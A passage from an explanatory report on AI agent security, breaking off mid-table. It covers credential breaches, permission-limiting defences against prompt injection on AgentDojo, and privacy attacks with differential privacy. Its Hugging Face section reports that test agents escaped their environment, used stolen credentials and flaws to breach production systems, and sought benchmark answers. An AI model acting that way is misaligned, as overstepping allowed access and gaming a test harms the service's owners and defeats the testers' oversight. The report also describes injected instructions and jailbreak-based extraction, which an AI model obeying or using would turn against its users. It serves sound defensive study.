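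McDonald's said that the researchers viewed only five of the exposed records and that Paradox.ai fixed the problem the same day. The 64 million figure may also overstate the number of people, since SecurityWeek uses it for both applicants and applications, and anyone who applied to three restaurants might be counted three times. Paradox.ai called the lapse an isolated incident, but Krebs on Security expressed some doubt because other recent security breaches had involved the company's employees in Vietnam.

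### Salesloft Drift: tokens that were already approved

Drift is an AI chat agent owned by Salesloft, a sales software company. Customers had used OAuth to connect Drift to their Salesforce accounts, where they kept records of their own clients. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues at Google, 2025) describes how an attacker used stolen Drift OAuth tokens to export large amounts of data from many of those accounts from 8 August to at least 18 August 2025. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organizations that might be affected.

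A second factor gave no protection here, because the customers' staff had already passed whatever login checks their companies required when they connected Drift, and from then on the tokens gave access without another login. Salesforce itself had no flaw for the attacker to exploit.

Short expiry would have helped less than the official advice might suggest, because the attacker also stole refresh tokens. Tying the tokens to a key held by Drift would have been a better defence, provided the attacker didn't get the key too, but that was up to the companies running the two services. Customers could do little to prevent the theft other than not connecting Drift.

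Customers could limit the harm by limiting the access they gave Drift. The attacker also had tokens for Drift's email integration, and on 9 August used them to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. These tokens opened only the accounts that customers had specifically connected to Drift, not other mailboxes at the same company.

The tokens gave access to far more in Salesforce. The attacker queried client accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases, and exported the results in bulk. A sales chatbot may well need to look up a client, but it's hard to see why it would need to export thousands of support cases, which can contain passwords that someone pasted in when asking for help. Larsen and colleagues believe the attacker mainly wanted credentials, and they saw the attacker search the stolen data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and access tokens for the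 data company Snowflake. NVIDIA's advice to keep secrets where an agent can't read them would have helped these customers too.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August, twelve days after the first known theft and two days after the last. Revocation prevented further use of the tokens but came too late to protect the data already taken. It was hard to tell which credentials needed replacing. Salesloft at first indicated that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected, but on 28 August Google advised every Drift customer to treat any token stored in or connected to the platform as potentially compromised.

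### Hugging Face: credentials lying within reach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of skill at exploiting software flaws, and were looking for the answers. OpenAI (2026) reports that they used stolen credentials together with previously unknown software flaws. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), Hugging Face said the intrusion reached some internal databases and service credentials, which programs use to identify themselves to one another.

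Accounts differ on how far this was a failure of authentication. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* treats it as an identity incident and argues that the agent never had to defeat an authentication control. Delinea sells identity products, so it has an interest in that reading. OpenAI's account gives more weight to the previously unknown flaws. The agents first reached the internet through a flaw in a package-management program, which no password policy would have fixed. The two accounts are compatible if the flaws gave the agents initial access and the credentials let them go further.

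On that view, better credentials would have limited the harm more than prevented it. Narrow scope probably matters most against an attacker this fast. Lorica cites Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, roughly 160 an hour. Most of them achieved nothing, but at that pace an automated attacker can try a great deal before even a one-hour token expires, unless the token opens only a single database.

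A smaller part of the incident looks more preventable. OpenAI found that its models had also used publicly exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services. Short-lived credentials would probably have expired before the models found them, rather than working until their owners cancelled them.

Separate identities for agents would have helped less, because an agent that uses a stolen credential appears in the records under someone else's name. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its own agents until 20 July. According to the software developer Simon Willison, OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke OpenAI's credentials. Hugging Face had already revoked them because they had been part of the attack.

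Although the intrusion was deep, the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets of benchmark solutions, according to Delinea. That is better evidence of what the agents wanted than of how well the controls worked, since an attacker seeking customer data would have spent those four and a half days looking for it. OpenAI has since tightened its defences, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* lists access controls among the basics in which the company is still investing.

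### What an internet scan can count

Neither breach reports nor red teams' reports can show how common weak authentication is, but internet scans come closer. A researcher contacts many internet addresses, or searches an index that a scanning company has built, and looks for replies typical of software that runs AI models or offers tools to agents. The researcher then checks whether the server asks for a credential. This is simple in principle for MCP servers, because one that follows the authorization specification refuses any request without a token, while an open server answers.

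An open MCP server doesn't necessarily violate the protocol, which makes authorization optional. A server that provides public weather forecasts doesn't need a login. Other open servers may be test machines with nothing on them, or decoys that security researchers use to watch attackers. The same server can also appear at more than one address.

Careful researchers who find an open server stop at its list of tools, because exploring further would usually mean using someone else's system without permission. The list may show that the server can search files, but not whether those files are confidential or whether a stranger has already read them. A reported count of open servers is therefore better read as the number of addresses worth checking than as the number of victims.

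Internet scans also miss servers inside company networks, which is where NVIDIA's testers found the unprotected agents. And a server that requires a credential may still be badly protected. McHire had a login page, and Drift's stolen tokens were genuine, so a scan that checked only for missing authentication would have counted both services as protected.

### Official guidance on agent identity

The US guidance on tokens is the most specific so far. NIST (2026) announced the final version, Interagency Report 8587, on 15 September. Besides the one-hour limit, it requires every token to name its intended service and services to reject any token that doesn't. It also prohibits writing tokens to logs. The guidance is voluntary, according to Mascellino.

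The report also recommends replacing signing keys, the cryptographic keys an authorization server uses to mark its tokens as genuine, at least every 90 days in high-impact systems and at least once a year elsewhere. The recommendation responds to two earlier intrusions, neither involving AI, in which attackers forged credentials instead of stealing them. In one, they took more than 60,000 emails from a government agency. Making tokens expire does little to stop attackers who can forge new ones.

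The guidance applies to the signed tokens that agents use, but not to the wider risks of giving agents access. NIST and the US cybersecurity agency CISA are still developing guidelines for those risks. NIST's main project on the subject began with a draft by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Much of the draft consists of questions, and one of the hardest is how to apply least privilege to an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions its task will require. The project covers agents inside organizations but, for now, not agents from untrusted outside sources.

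The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST followed it with the August post on bad habits and, on 27 October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, is still collecting comments, according to its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the page's current term for AI.) NCCoE plans to publish a practice guide with worked examples built from commercial products. Until it appears, companies have to piece together their own approach from standards that mostly predate agents.

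The July 2026 revision of the MCP specification requires a server that uses authorization to reject tokens issued for any other service, and forbids it to pass them along. This reduces the chance that a careless or hostile tool server will reuse a token elsewhere. The revision also discourages letting programs register themselves automatically with an authorization server, which the November 2025 version allowed without discouraging it. Under the preferred method, a program identifies itself by a web address where the authorization server can look up its details.

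These rules apply to servers that agents reach over the web. For a server that runs on the user's own computer and exchanges text directly with the agent's software, the specification advises against the OAuth process. The server should instead take its credentials from the environment it runs in. If the agent runs in the same environment, this conflicts with NVIDIA's advice on secrets.

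## Experiments on limiting an AI agent's permissions

An access token's scope may let an agent make payments without limiting who receives them. Researchers have tested more specific limits in simulated offices and banks by planting instructions in the material an agent reads and counting how often the attack succeeds. The limits stop most attacks, but they are much less effective when an attack needs only permissions that the user's task requires as well. They also block some legitimate work.

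### AgentDojo's tasks and scores

Most of the experiments use AgentDojo, a free test bed that simulates an office, a Slack chat workspace, a travel agency and a bank (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). A user task is a request, such as paying the bill in a certain file, which the agent carries out with tools that read or change the simulated world. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The test bed plants the attacker's instructions where an outsider could plausibly have put them, such as in an email or a web page. Pairing the 97 user tasks with the attackers' goals gives 629 attack cases.

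AgentDojo scores results with ordinary code that checks the agent's answer and the state of the simulated world, such as whether money has moved. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. The attack success rate is the share of attack cases in which the attack succeeds. The task completion rate is the share of user tasks the agent completes when no attack is under way. Completion under attack is the share of attack cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.

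The simplest limit is to take away the tools a task doesn't need. Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, did this with seL4, a small operating-system kernel that lets a program use only what its owner has granted. On AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks, attack success fell from 48% to 7%. Task completion fell from 68% to 58%, though the test was so small that this drop could be due to chance. The fooled model made 2,095 calls to functions it had not been granted, and the kernel blocked them all. These results are a best case, because Alhindi chose each agent's tools using AgentDojo's own solution to the task, and a real company would not have such solutions.

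Every attack that still succeeded used only tools that the task needed, and about half used the payment tool. Debenedetti and colleagues had already found that the tools needed for the task were enough to carry out the attack in 17% of their attack cases. Stopping those attacks requires limits on how the agent uses a tool.

### Progent: a rule for each call

Suppose a company asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice. The company's records list the supplier's account as A, but someone has altered the invoice to name account B. The agent needs the payment tool, so a useful limit has to depend on which account would receive the money.

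*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a checking program between the agent and its tools. Its policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to one tool under certain conditions, such as a particular recipient or a maximum amount. The program applies the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. After a blocked call, the agent gets an error message and can carry on with the rest of the task. The check doesn't use a model, so a persuasive email can't influence it.

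A model writes many of the rules, because nobody could write a policy by hand for every request. It drafts the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything an outsider could have altered. As the agent learns more, the model may propose changes. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, then checks whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one blocked. The change takes effect automatically only if the new policy allows no such call; otherwise, it needs approval.

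Progent guarantees that the agent's permissions never grow without approval, whatever the agent reads. This guarantee depends on an honest user request, a sound initial policy and an approver who rejects bad changes. In the invoice case, the company could add a permanent rule that forbids payments to any account outside its records. Progent would then block a payment to B even if the policy for the task allowed it.

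### CaMeL: a plan made before reading

CaMeL, a 2025 design by a group that included two of AgentDojo's authors, keeps untrusted text away from the model that does the planning. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works. With the invoice, it would go like this:

1. A planning model sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program: read the invoice, extract the account and the amount, make one payment.
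2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the invoice. The planning model never sees its text.
3. Another model, which has no tools, extracts the account and the amount.
4. The interpreter labels both values as coming from the invoice, and it keeps the label on anything computed from them.
5. Before the payment, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. A rule that a recipient may not come from an outside document stops the payment to B.

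The fixed plan guarantees that text in the invoice can't add an action, such as a second payment or a change of password. The text can affect which branch of the plan runs, but only among branches the planning model wrote beforehand. The plan doesn't protect the details of an action already in it, such as which account gets paid. If the company left out the rule in step 5, CaMeL would follow the plan and pay account B.

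The labels also have to stay attached to the data through step 3. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that supply false data instead of instructions, and 23.1% of them succeeded against CaMeL. CaMeL's published code dropped the labels when the model without tools extracted a value, which would have let an extracted account number get past the recipient rule. None of the attacks succeeded in CaMeL's strict mode, so the weakness was in the code rather than in the idea of tracking data.

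Peters-Gill and colleagues found a different gap when agents pass work to one another. They gave each of three agents its own CaMeL protection. One agent fetched job applicants' details from a database, and a coordinating agent summarized them in its instructions to a messaging agent. The messaging agent's planning model treated the whole instruction as trusted, including text that an attacker had planted in the database, so the agent sent the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers' fix, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data separately and rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output. Across five models, attacks on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The researchers ran these tests without any data policies, so the 0.0% result is evidence for the fixed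 plans but not for or against rules like the one in step 5.

### FIDES: labels for trust and secrecy

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft design that gives each piece of data two labels. One records whether an outsider could have influenced the data, and the other lists who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result is marked as open to outside influence if any source was, and only people who may read every source may read the result. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one file, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

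FIDES plans one step at a time, whereas CaMeL writes the whole plan first. When a tool returns an untrusted invoice, FIDES stores the text in a hidden variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool without reading the text, or have a separate model without tools extract something from it. The planning model can also read the text itself, but FIDES then treats the whole conversation as untrusted from that point on.

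Before an action with consequences, software can check that the decision to act came from a trusted conversation and that everyone who will receive the data has permission to read it. An agent that has opened the invoice therefore can't pay anybody. If the agent passes along the extracted account number without opening the invoice, the decision to pay is trusted but the recipient isn't. A company can stop the payment to B by requiring a trusted recipient, while still allowing untrusted text in the payment's message field.

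The secrecy guarantee covers only direct flows of data, so someone who can see which tools the agent uses might still infer something from its choices. The guarantees also depend on correct labels, sensible rules, an honest user request, and honest tool descriptions. FIDES can make an exception for very short answers. For example, a policy may let the agent use a yes or no answer about whether an untrusted email asks for a meeting, because one bit is too little to carry an instruction.

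### When the task needs the same permission

The recipient rule also blocks payment of honest invoices, because their account numbers come from outside documents too. The labels show where a number came from but not whether it is right. If the company has no record of a new supplier, a true account number and a false one reach the payment tool with identical labels. A company that wants the agent to pay new suppliers on its own has to allow payments to account numbers from outside documents, which also allows the payment to B. Progent has the same problem. The request "pay this invoice" doesn't identify the account, so either the first policy allows any recipient or somebody has to approve the account after the agent has read the document.

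The company can avoid this by taking the account number from its own records, as long as an attacker can't get the agent to change them. Alhindi tested whether an attacker could do so in a simulated accounts department of five agents. Only one agent could read suppliers' email, and making a payment required two others. The coordinating agent could edit the bank's list of payees, because adding suppliers was part of its job. The test email came from a supplier's usual address with a genuine invoice and a note asking any AI assistant to change the supplier's account. In 7 of 40 runs, the coordinator changed it. No money went to the new account, because the team had already approved the invoices with the old one, but the next payment would have gone there.

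Each agent in that team had narrow permissions, and the coordinator stayed within its own. Alhindi replaced the email-reading agent with a simple program that passes on only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. The note then reached no agent, and no account changed in 40 runs. This works because paying an invoice takes only a few fixed fields. It would not work for an agent that summarizes customer complaints, which needs the customer's own words.

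### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Researchers have tested all three designs on AgentDojo. The CaMeL figures below come from *AgentSys* (2026), which presents a competing design. The last row shows SecureClaw, which Ma and Schmid (2026) built to keep sensitive data away from the agent and to tie each approval to one exact request.

| Design | Test | Attack success, without and with | Tasks completed with no attack, without and with |
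|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Shi and colleagues, GPT-4o | 39.9%, 1.0% | Little change |
| CaMeL | *AgentSys*, GPT-4o mini | 30.66%, 0% | 63.54%, 29.97% |
| FIDES | Costa and colleagues, GPT-4o | 152 successful attacks, 0 | Office 75%, 59%; travel 70%, 41%; banking 98.8%, 52.5%; Slack 93.3%, 47.6% |
| SecureClaw | Ma and Schmid, GPT-4o mini | 31.48%, 0.64% | 70.10%, 60.82% |

The rows can't be used to rank the designs, because the models and test conditions differ. Ma and Schmid also ran three other defences on the same cases as SecureClaw. With one of them, Faramesh, the agent completed exactly as many tasks as with SecureClaw, but 22.89% of attacks still succeeded, so completing fewer tasks doesn't by itself give an agent much protection.

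Progent's 1.0% attack success rate is weaker evidence for its guarantee than it looks, because the experimenters automatically approved every proposal to widen the policy, to imitate a careless user. The guarantee restricts very little under those conditions, so the result mostly shows that the policy-writing model seldom proposed anything harmful. When a person reviewed the first policy and every proposal to widen it, attack success fell to 0%.

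When FIDES used hidden variables but no rules, 21 attacks still succeeded, because the agent could open a variable and follow instructions it found there. Adding the rules reduced that to zero, but also blocked many tasks in which the agent must read something before it can decide what to do. Costa and colleagues count about 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks as this kind, compared with 5% of the office tasks. Some banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocks most of these because it can't distinguish instructions the user wants followed from ones an attacker has planted.

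More capable models lose less performance when their permissions are limited. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and 41% with GPT-4o. On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered performance by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models and 13.4 points across the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered performance by less than one further point for those two.

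The measured benefit also shrinks with stronger models. In the same study, AgentDojo's stock attacks never succeeded against an unprotected GPT-5.5. The model may still be vulnerable to attacks that, unlike these, adapt to their target, but a 0% attack success rate on AgentDojo is now weak evidence that a defence works. An agent can also reach 0% by doing very little. *The Same Zero* (2026) reports that filtering an agent's tools cut attack success on the banking tasks from 4.3% to 0.0%, but also cut task completion from 86.6% to 25.0%.

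Less predictable work is harder for these defences. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested several on more open-ended tasks, and with every defence run on GPT-4o, the agent completed far fewer tasks than it did unprotected. *Kairos* (2026) presents a newer design that can hold back an action's effects while the agent keeps working. An agent using it completed almost as many tasks as an unprotected agent when there was no attack (51.7% against 53.3%), but far fewer under attack (37.1% against 55.5%).

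Planning ahead is harder still for agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had CaMeL's planning model write branches in advance for whatever might appear, such as a cookie notice. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still use a fake button to steer it down one of the planned branches. Rules about data help little here, because the same click might log in or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen.

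### Writing the rules and approving exceptions

Permission limits are worth losing some tasks because, as NVIDIA argued, they still hold when the model has been fooled. Alhindi tested this by replacing the model with a script that made every call the attacker needed. The kernel still stopped 181 of 248 attacks, and the rest used only functions that the task required. According to *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), OWASP's verification standard similarly requires application code or a policy engine, not the model, to make access decisions about an agent's actions.

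Permission limits protect an agent only as well as their rules are written. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on complete and correct policies, which people often get wrong. In *The Same Zero*, one check missed AgentDojo's email tool because of a single letter. It looked for a field called "recipient", but the tool calls it "recipients". *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested another permission layer with a model that the attacker fully controlled. Across 609 pairs of task and attack, 18 attacks got through, four of them because the policy lacked a rule about a combination of actions.

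Rules also need upkeep, and Tallam and Miller (2025) warn in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that a company with hundreds of tools will end up with duplicated and inconsistent policies. They suggest keeping shared rules in one place and sorting actions by risk, so that reading a calendar needs no confirmation but a wire transfer needs strong approval. Sorting by risk would spare most employees many confirmation prompts, but it would remove few for an agent that pays invoices all day, since every payment is in the highest tier.

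Progent needs approval for only 6% of policy updates, but the 0% attack rate depended on a person reviewing each request properly, and Microsoft's testers found that real approvers become fatigued. SecureClaw ties each approval to the recipient, so an agent can't get approval to pay account A and then pay account B. If the request names B from the start, the approver has to notice that B is the wrong account, which requires knowing the supplier's real account number from a source other than the invoice.

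## Proofs, audits and extraction tests of data privacy

Limits on an agent's permissions do not protect private data the model learned in training, such as a phone number in an old customer email. To keep such data from leaking, a company has to act before or during training, or change the model afterwards. None of these measures would have stopped EchoLeak, which took data the model was reading at the time.

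### Was this record in the training data?

Membership inference works because a model tends to predict its training data slightly better than similar data it has never seen. In the strongest attacks, the attacker trains many reference models, some with the record in question and some without it, and checks which group the target model resembles more closely on that record. The attack can do harm without revealing any of the record's text. For example, if a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients' records, anyone who learns that a person's record was used also learns that the person has had cancer.

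Researchers often score these attacks by their true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. The true-positive rate is the share of training records that the attack correctly flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of other records that it wrongly flags. If an attacker checks 100,000 people, of whom 100 were in the training data, a false-positive rate of 1% means that the attack wrongly flags about 1,000 people. Most of the people it flags were therefore not in the training data, even if it finds all 100 who were. Another common score, the AUC, is the probability that the attack rates a random training record above a random outside one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1.

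Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested the attack on language models in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 reference models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Under typical conditions, with a large dataset and a single pass over it, the AUC stayed below 0.7. Repeated passes made the attack much more effective, raising the AUC for a model with 140 million parameters from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. A company that fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model further on its own data) may go over a small set of private records many times, which probably puts those records at more risk.

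Some of the higher scores in earlier research came from a flaw in the test. In WikiMIA, a common benchmark, the training records describe older events than the records outside the training set do. *Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) reached an AUC of 0.97 on it with a simple classifier that used only the words in each record, not the model.

A low average success rate for attacks can also hide serious risks to a few people. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) attacked diagnostic models trained on seven medical datasets, using 200 models per dataset so that they could measure the risk to each patient separately. On average, the attack did little better than guessing, but for some patients it was almost always right. In a set of skin images, the share of patients for whom the attack had an AUC of at least 0.95 rose from zero with a small model to one in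 ten with a much larger one. In a set of health records, patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, were more than twice as common among the most vulnerable records as in the whole dataset. The study did not test language models, but for those too, a good average score does not mean that unusual patients are safe.

### Getting the text back out

An extraction test checks whether a model will reproduce its training data. In 2021, researchers showed that targeted queries could recover individual training examples from OpenAI's GPT-2, according to *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026). *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that they extracted hundreds of word-for-word sequences, some of them rare and sensitive. In 2023, another group used a repetitive prompt to make ChatGPT depart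 from its usual chatbot style and output training data. The longest passage they recovered was just over 4,000 characters.

A capable model can complete a predictable sentence it has never seen, so a match with the training data doesn't prove that the model memorized it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often such matches occur with OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public. They gave it the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles dated after its training. The model completed the next ten tokens (short pieces of text, often words or parts of words) exactly for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones. Good prediction alone could therefore account for about a quarter of the apparent memorization. With 50 tokens the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so a long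 match is much better evidence of memorization.

Commercial models have safeguards against reproducing training data, but these don't always work. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four models in August and September 2025. They supplied a short passage from the start of a book, asked the model to continue, then kept asking for more. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. From *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* they recovered 95.8% of the text with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% with Grok 3 and 4.0% with GPT-4.1. They had to jailbreak Claude and GPT-4.1 first, but not the other two. The Claude run cost about $120 and the Gemini run $2.44.

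These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each. GPT-4.1's figure is low partly because it refused to continue after the first chapter, and it may have memorized more than it would reproduce. Most attempts on other books recovered 10% or less. Attempts on a novel published after the models were trained recovered nothing, as expected.

Famous books are also easier to extract than most private data, because copies of them appear all over the internet. An email that appears once in the training data is much harder to extract. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that the open model Llama 3.1 70B had memorized heavily, according to *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025).

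Maricato's main experiment tested personal details instead of books, using 500 documents that each contained a real email address or phone number. The documents came from the training data of Pythia, a family of open research models. Maricato gave the model the text just before the detail and collected 32 continuations. A document counted as leaked only if the exact detail appeared in at least one of them and did not appear when the model got unrelated text instead. The largest model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, leaked details from 83 documents, or 16.6%. The smallest, with 410 million, leaked details from 5.6%. Email addresses leaked about twice as often as phone numbers, and details in computer code about three times as often as those in prose.

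Maricato's attacker already has part of the document, but some leaks don't require that. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes sending GPT-J-6B, another open model, 5,000 prompts that contained no personal information. On average, the replies contained 374 different real addresses from the Enron emails, a public collection in the model's training data. Checking the addresses against that collection was necessary because language models also invent addresses that look real.

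An attacker can't always realistically extract the text a model has memorized. Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but an attacker allowed 100,000 attempts could expect to extract only 12.3% word for word. Hayes and colleagues found an even wider gap between membership inference and extraction. Of the 1,000 records their attack most confidently placed in the training data, 713 were in it. Extracting even the easiest of those would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A model can therefore pass an extraction test and still let an attacker infer whose records it was trained on.

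### Planted records

A developer can test its own training by planting marker records, often called canaries, and looking for them afterwards. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), researchers planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the fine-tuning data, divided into six groups that appeared different numbers of times, and kept back 1,000 similar ones. If the model completes the planted details more often than the others, it must have learned them in training, and comparing the six groups shows how much repetition that takes.

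The choice of marker affects what the test can establish. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) explains that strange markers leave a stronger trace, which gives a better idea of the worst case, while ordinary ones may do more to reassure users that data like theirs is safe. Planting many markers in one training run avoids training a new model for each test, but *Detectability without Interference* (2026) reports that single-run audits still detect less than audits over many runs.

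As with any red-team test, a clean result doesn't rule out a better attack. Only a proof can do that.

### Collecting less, removing duplicates and redacting

The surest way to keep data from leaking is to leave it out of the training set or the request, but some details are needed. *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (2026) finds that the value of a sensitive detail depends on what the user wants and on which other details are present. A patient's age matters to a question about a drug dose but not to a request to translate a letter, so one rule for every request will remove either too much or too little.

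Removing duplicates from training data should reduce leaks because models memorize repeated text more readily. Maricato tested this by comparing two versions of a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. The version trained on the full dataset leaked details from 12.8% of the documents, and the version trained without near-duplicate documents leaked details from 14.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

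Removing duplicates may still help, because the test was too small to detect an improvement of a few percentage points. The developers of Pythia had also trained both versions on the same total amount of text, so the second model went over its smaller dataset about one and a half times, which put back some of the repetition. But removing duplicate documents doesn't remove text that is repeated across different documents, such as an email signature that appears in a hundred different messages.

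Redaction removes names, account numbers and other identifying details from training data or from text sent to a model. The remaining details may still identify someone. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) gives the example of a 37-year-old female nephrologist in Brisbane, a description that includes no name but fits few people.

Language models with web search have made it easier to re-identify people in redacted data. Anthropic released interviews with scientists and others about their use of AI, after redacting some details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), a researcher used a model with web search to recover some of the redacted details. The model's safeguards did not stop the attack, because each request looked harmless on its own. *AgentDoxx* (2026) reports that another group's system re-identified 9 of 33 scientists in the same collection.

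How a company redacts also matters. *SurrogateShield* (2026) compares visible placeholders, which show where a detail was removed, with realistic substitutes, such as a different name. In a small trial of 100 queries, an attacking model recovered 1.53% of the original values behind placeholders and none behind substitutes. Even a perfect substitute for the doctor's name would leave her age, specialty and city in place.

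### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy doesn't try to identify the sensitive parts of a record. Instead, it limits how much any record can affect the trained model. Let D be a training set and D′ the same set with one record removed. Training involves random choices, so either set could produce many different models. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every collection S of possible models,

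P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ,

and the same holds when D and D′ change places. In words, adding one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. The number e is about 2.718. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and at ε = 0 with δ = 0 the record would have no effect at all.

The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let S be all the models that would lead an attacker to say "this record was in the training data". If the record was there, the probability of landing in S is the attack's true-positive rate. If it wasn't, the probability is the false-positive rate. Therefore

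true positives ≤ e^ε × false positives + δ.

With a false-positive rate of 1% and a negligible δ, the bound works out as follows:

| ε | e^ε | Most true positives the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 54.6% |
| 8 | 2,981 | No limit, since the bound is far above 100% |

At ε = 1, an attacker who accepts a 1% false-positive rate can find at most about 2.7% of the training records, which is hardly better than guessing. At ε = 8, the bound doesn't rule out an attack that finds every record at that same rate. It limits attacks only when the false-positive rate is below about 0.03%.

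Where the bound applies, it holds even for attacks that nobody has invented yet and for an attacker who knows every other record in the training set. Nobody can weaken it later by working on the finished model without the original data, a property that *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) calls post-processing invariance. No jailbreak can therefore undo the guarantee. It does weaken if the developer trains something else on the same records, because the privacy losses add up.

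Training at ε = 8 may protect privacy better in practice than the proof guarantees. *LLM-CEG* (2026) reports that a membership attack did no better against a model trained at ε = 8 than against one trained at ε = 0.5. This result is somewhat reassuring, but it covers only one attack, and a company should not advertise it as a mathematical guarantee.

### How private training works

Ordinary training repeatedly shows the model a batch of examples and adjusts its parameters to fit them better. The usual private version, called DP-SGD, changes how each example contributes:

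1. The program picks a batch at random, so that each example has only a small chance of being in it.
2. For each example separately, it computes the gradient, a list of the changes to the parameters that would make the model fit that example better.
3. It clips the gradient. If the limit is 1 and a gradient has length 5, the program divides it by 5. It leaves a gradient of length 0.4 alone.
4. It adds the clipped gradients together, then adds random noise in proportion to the clipping limit.
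5. It divides by the batch size and updates the model.
6. An accounting program works out the total privacy loss over all the updates. The developer chooses the amount of noise so that this total stays within the intended ε and δ.

Clipping limits how much any one record can change the model, because a very unusual record could otherwise have an effect too large for any fixed amount of noise to hide.

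Google used this method for VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters that it trained privately from the start. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports 100,000 updates, batches of about 518,000 examples, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.61 times the clipping limit. The result was ε ≤ 2, with δ at about one in ten billion. Batches have to be this large because the noise must be big enough to hide one example but small compared with the combined contribution of all the examples in the batch.

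Google then tested about a million samples of the training data by giving the model 50 tokens and checking whether it produced the next 50. Google detected no memorization, even when it counted slightly altered copies as matches, whereas every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy showed some.

A cheaper option is to start with an ordinary model and use private training only to fine-tune it. This protects the company's own records, but not personal data the original developer collected. Google warns that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security.

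### The price in knowledge

VaultGemma is much less capable than Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size. Google compares it to non-private models from about five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) tested the models by having them write encyclopedia articles and measuring the share of their claims that the real Wikipedia article supported. The first three rows below are Google's results, and the last two are from that paper.

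| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
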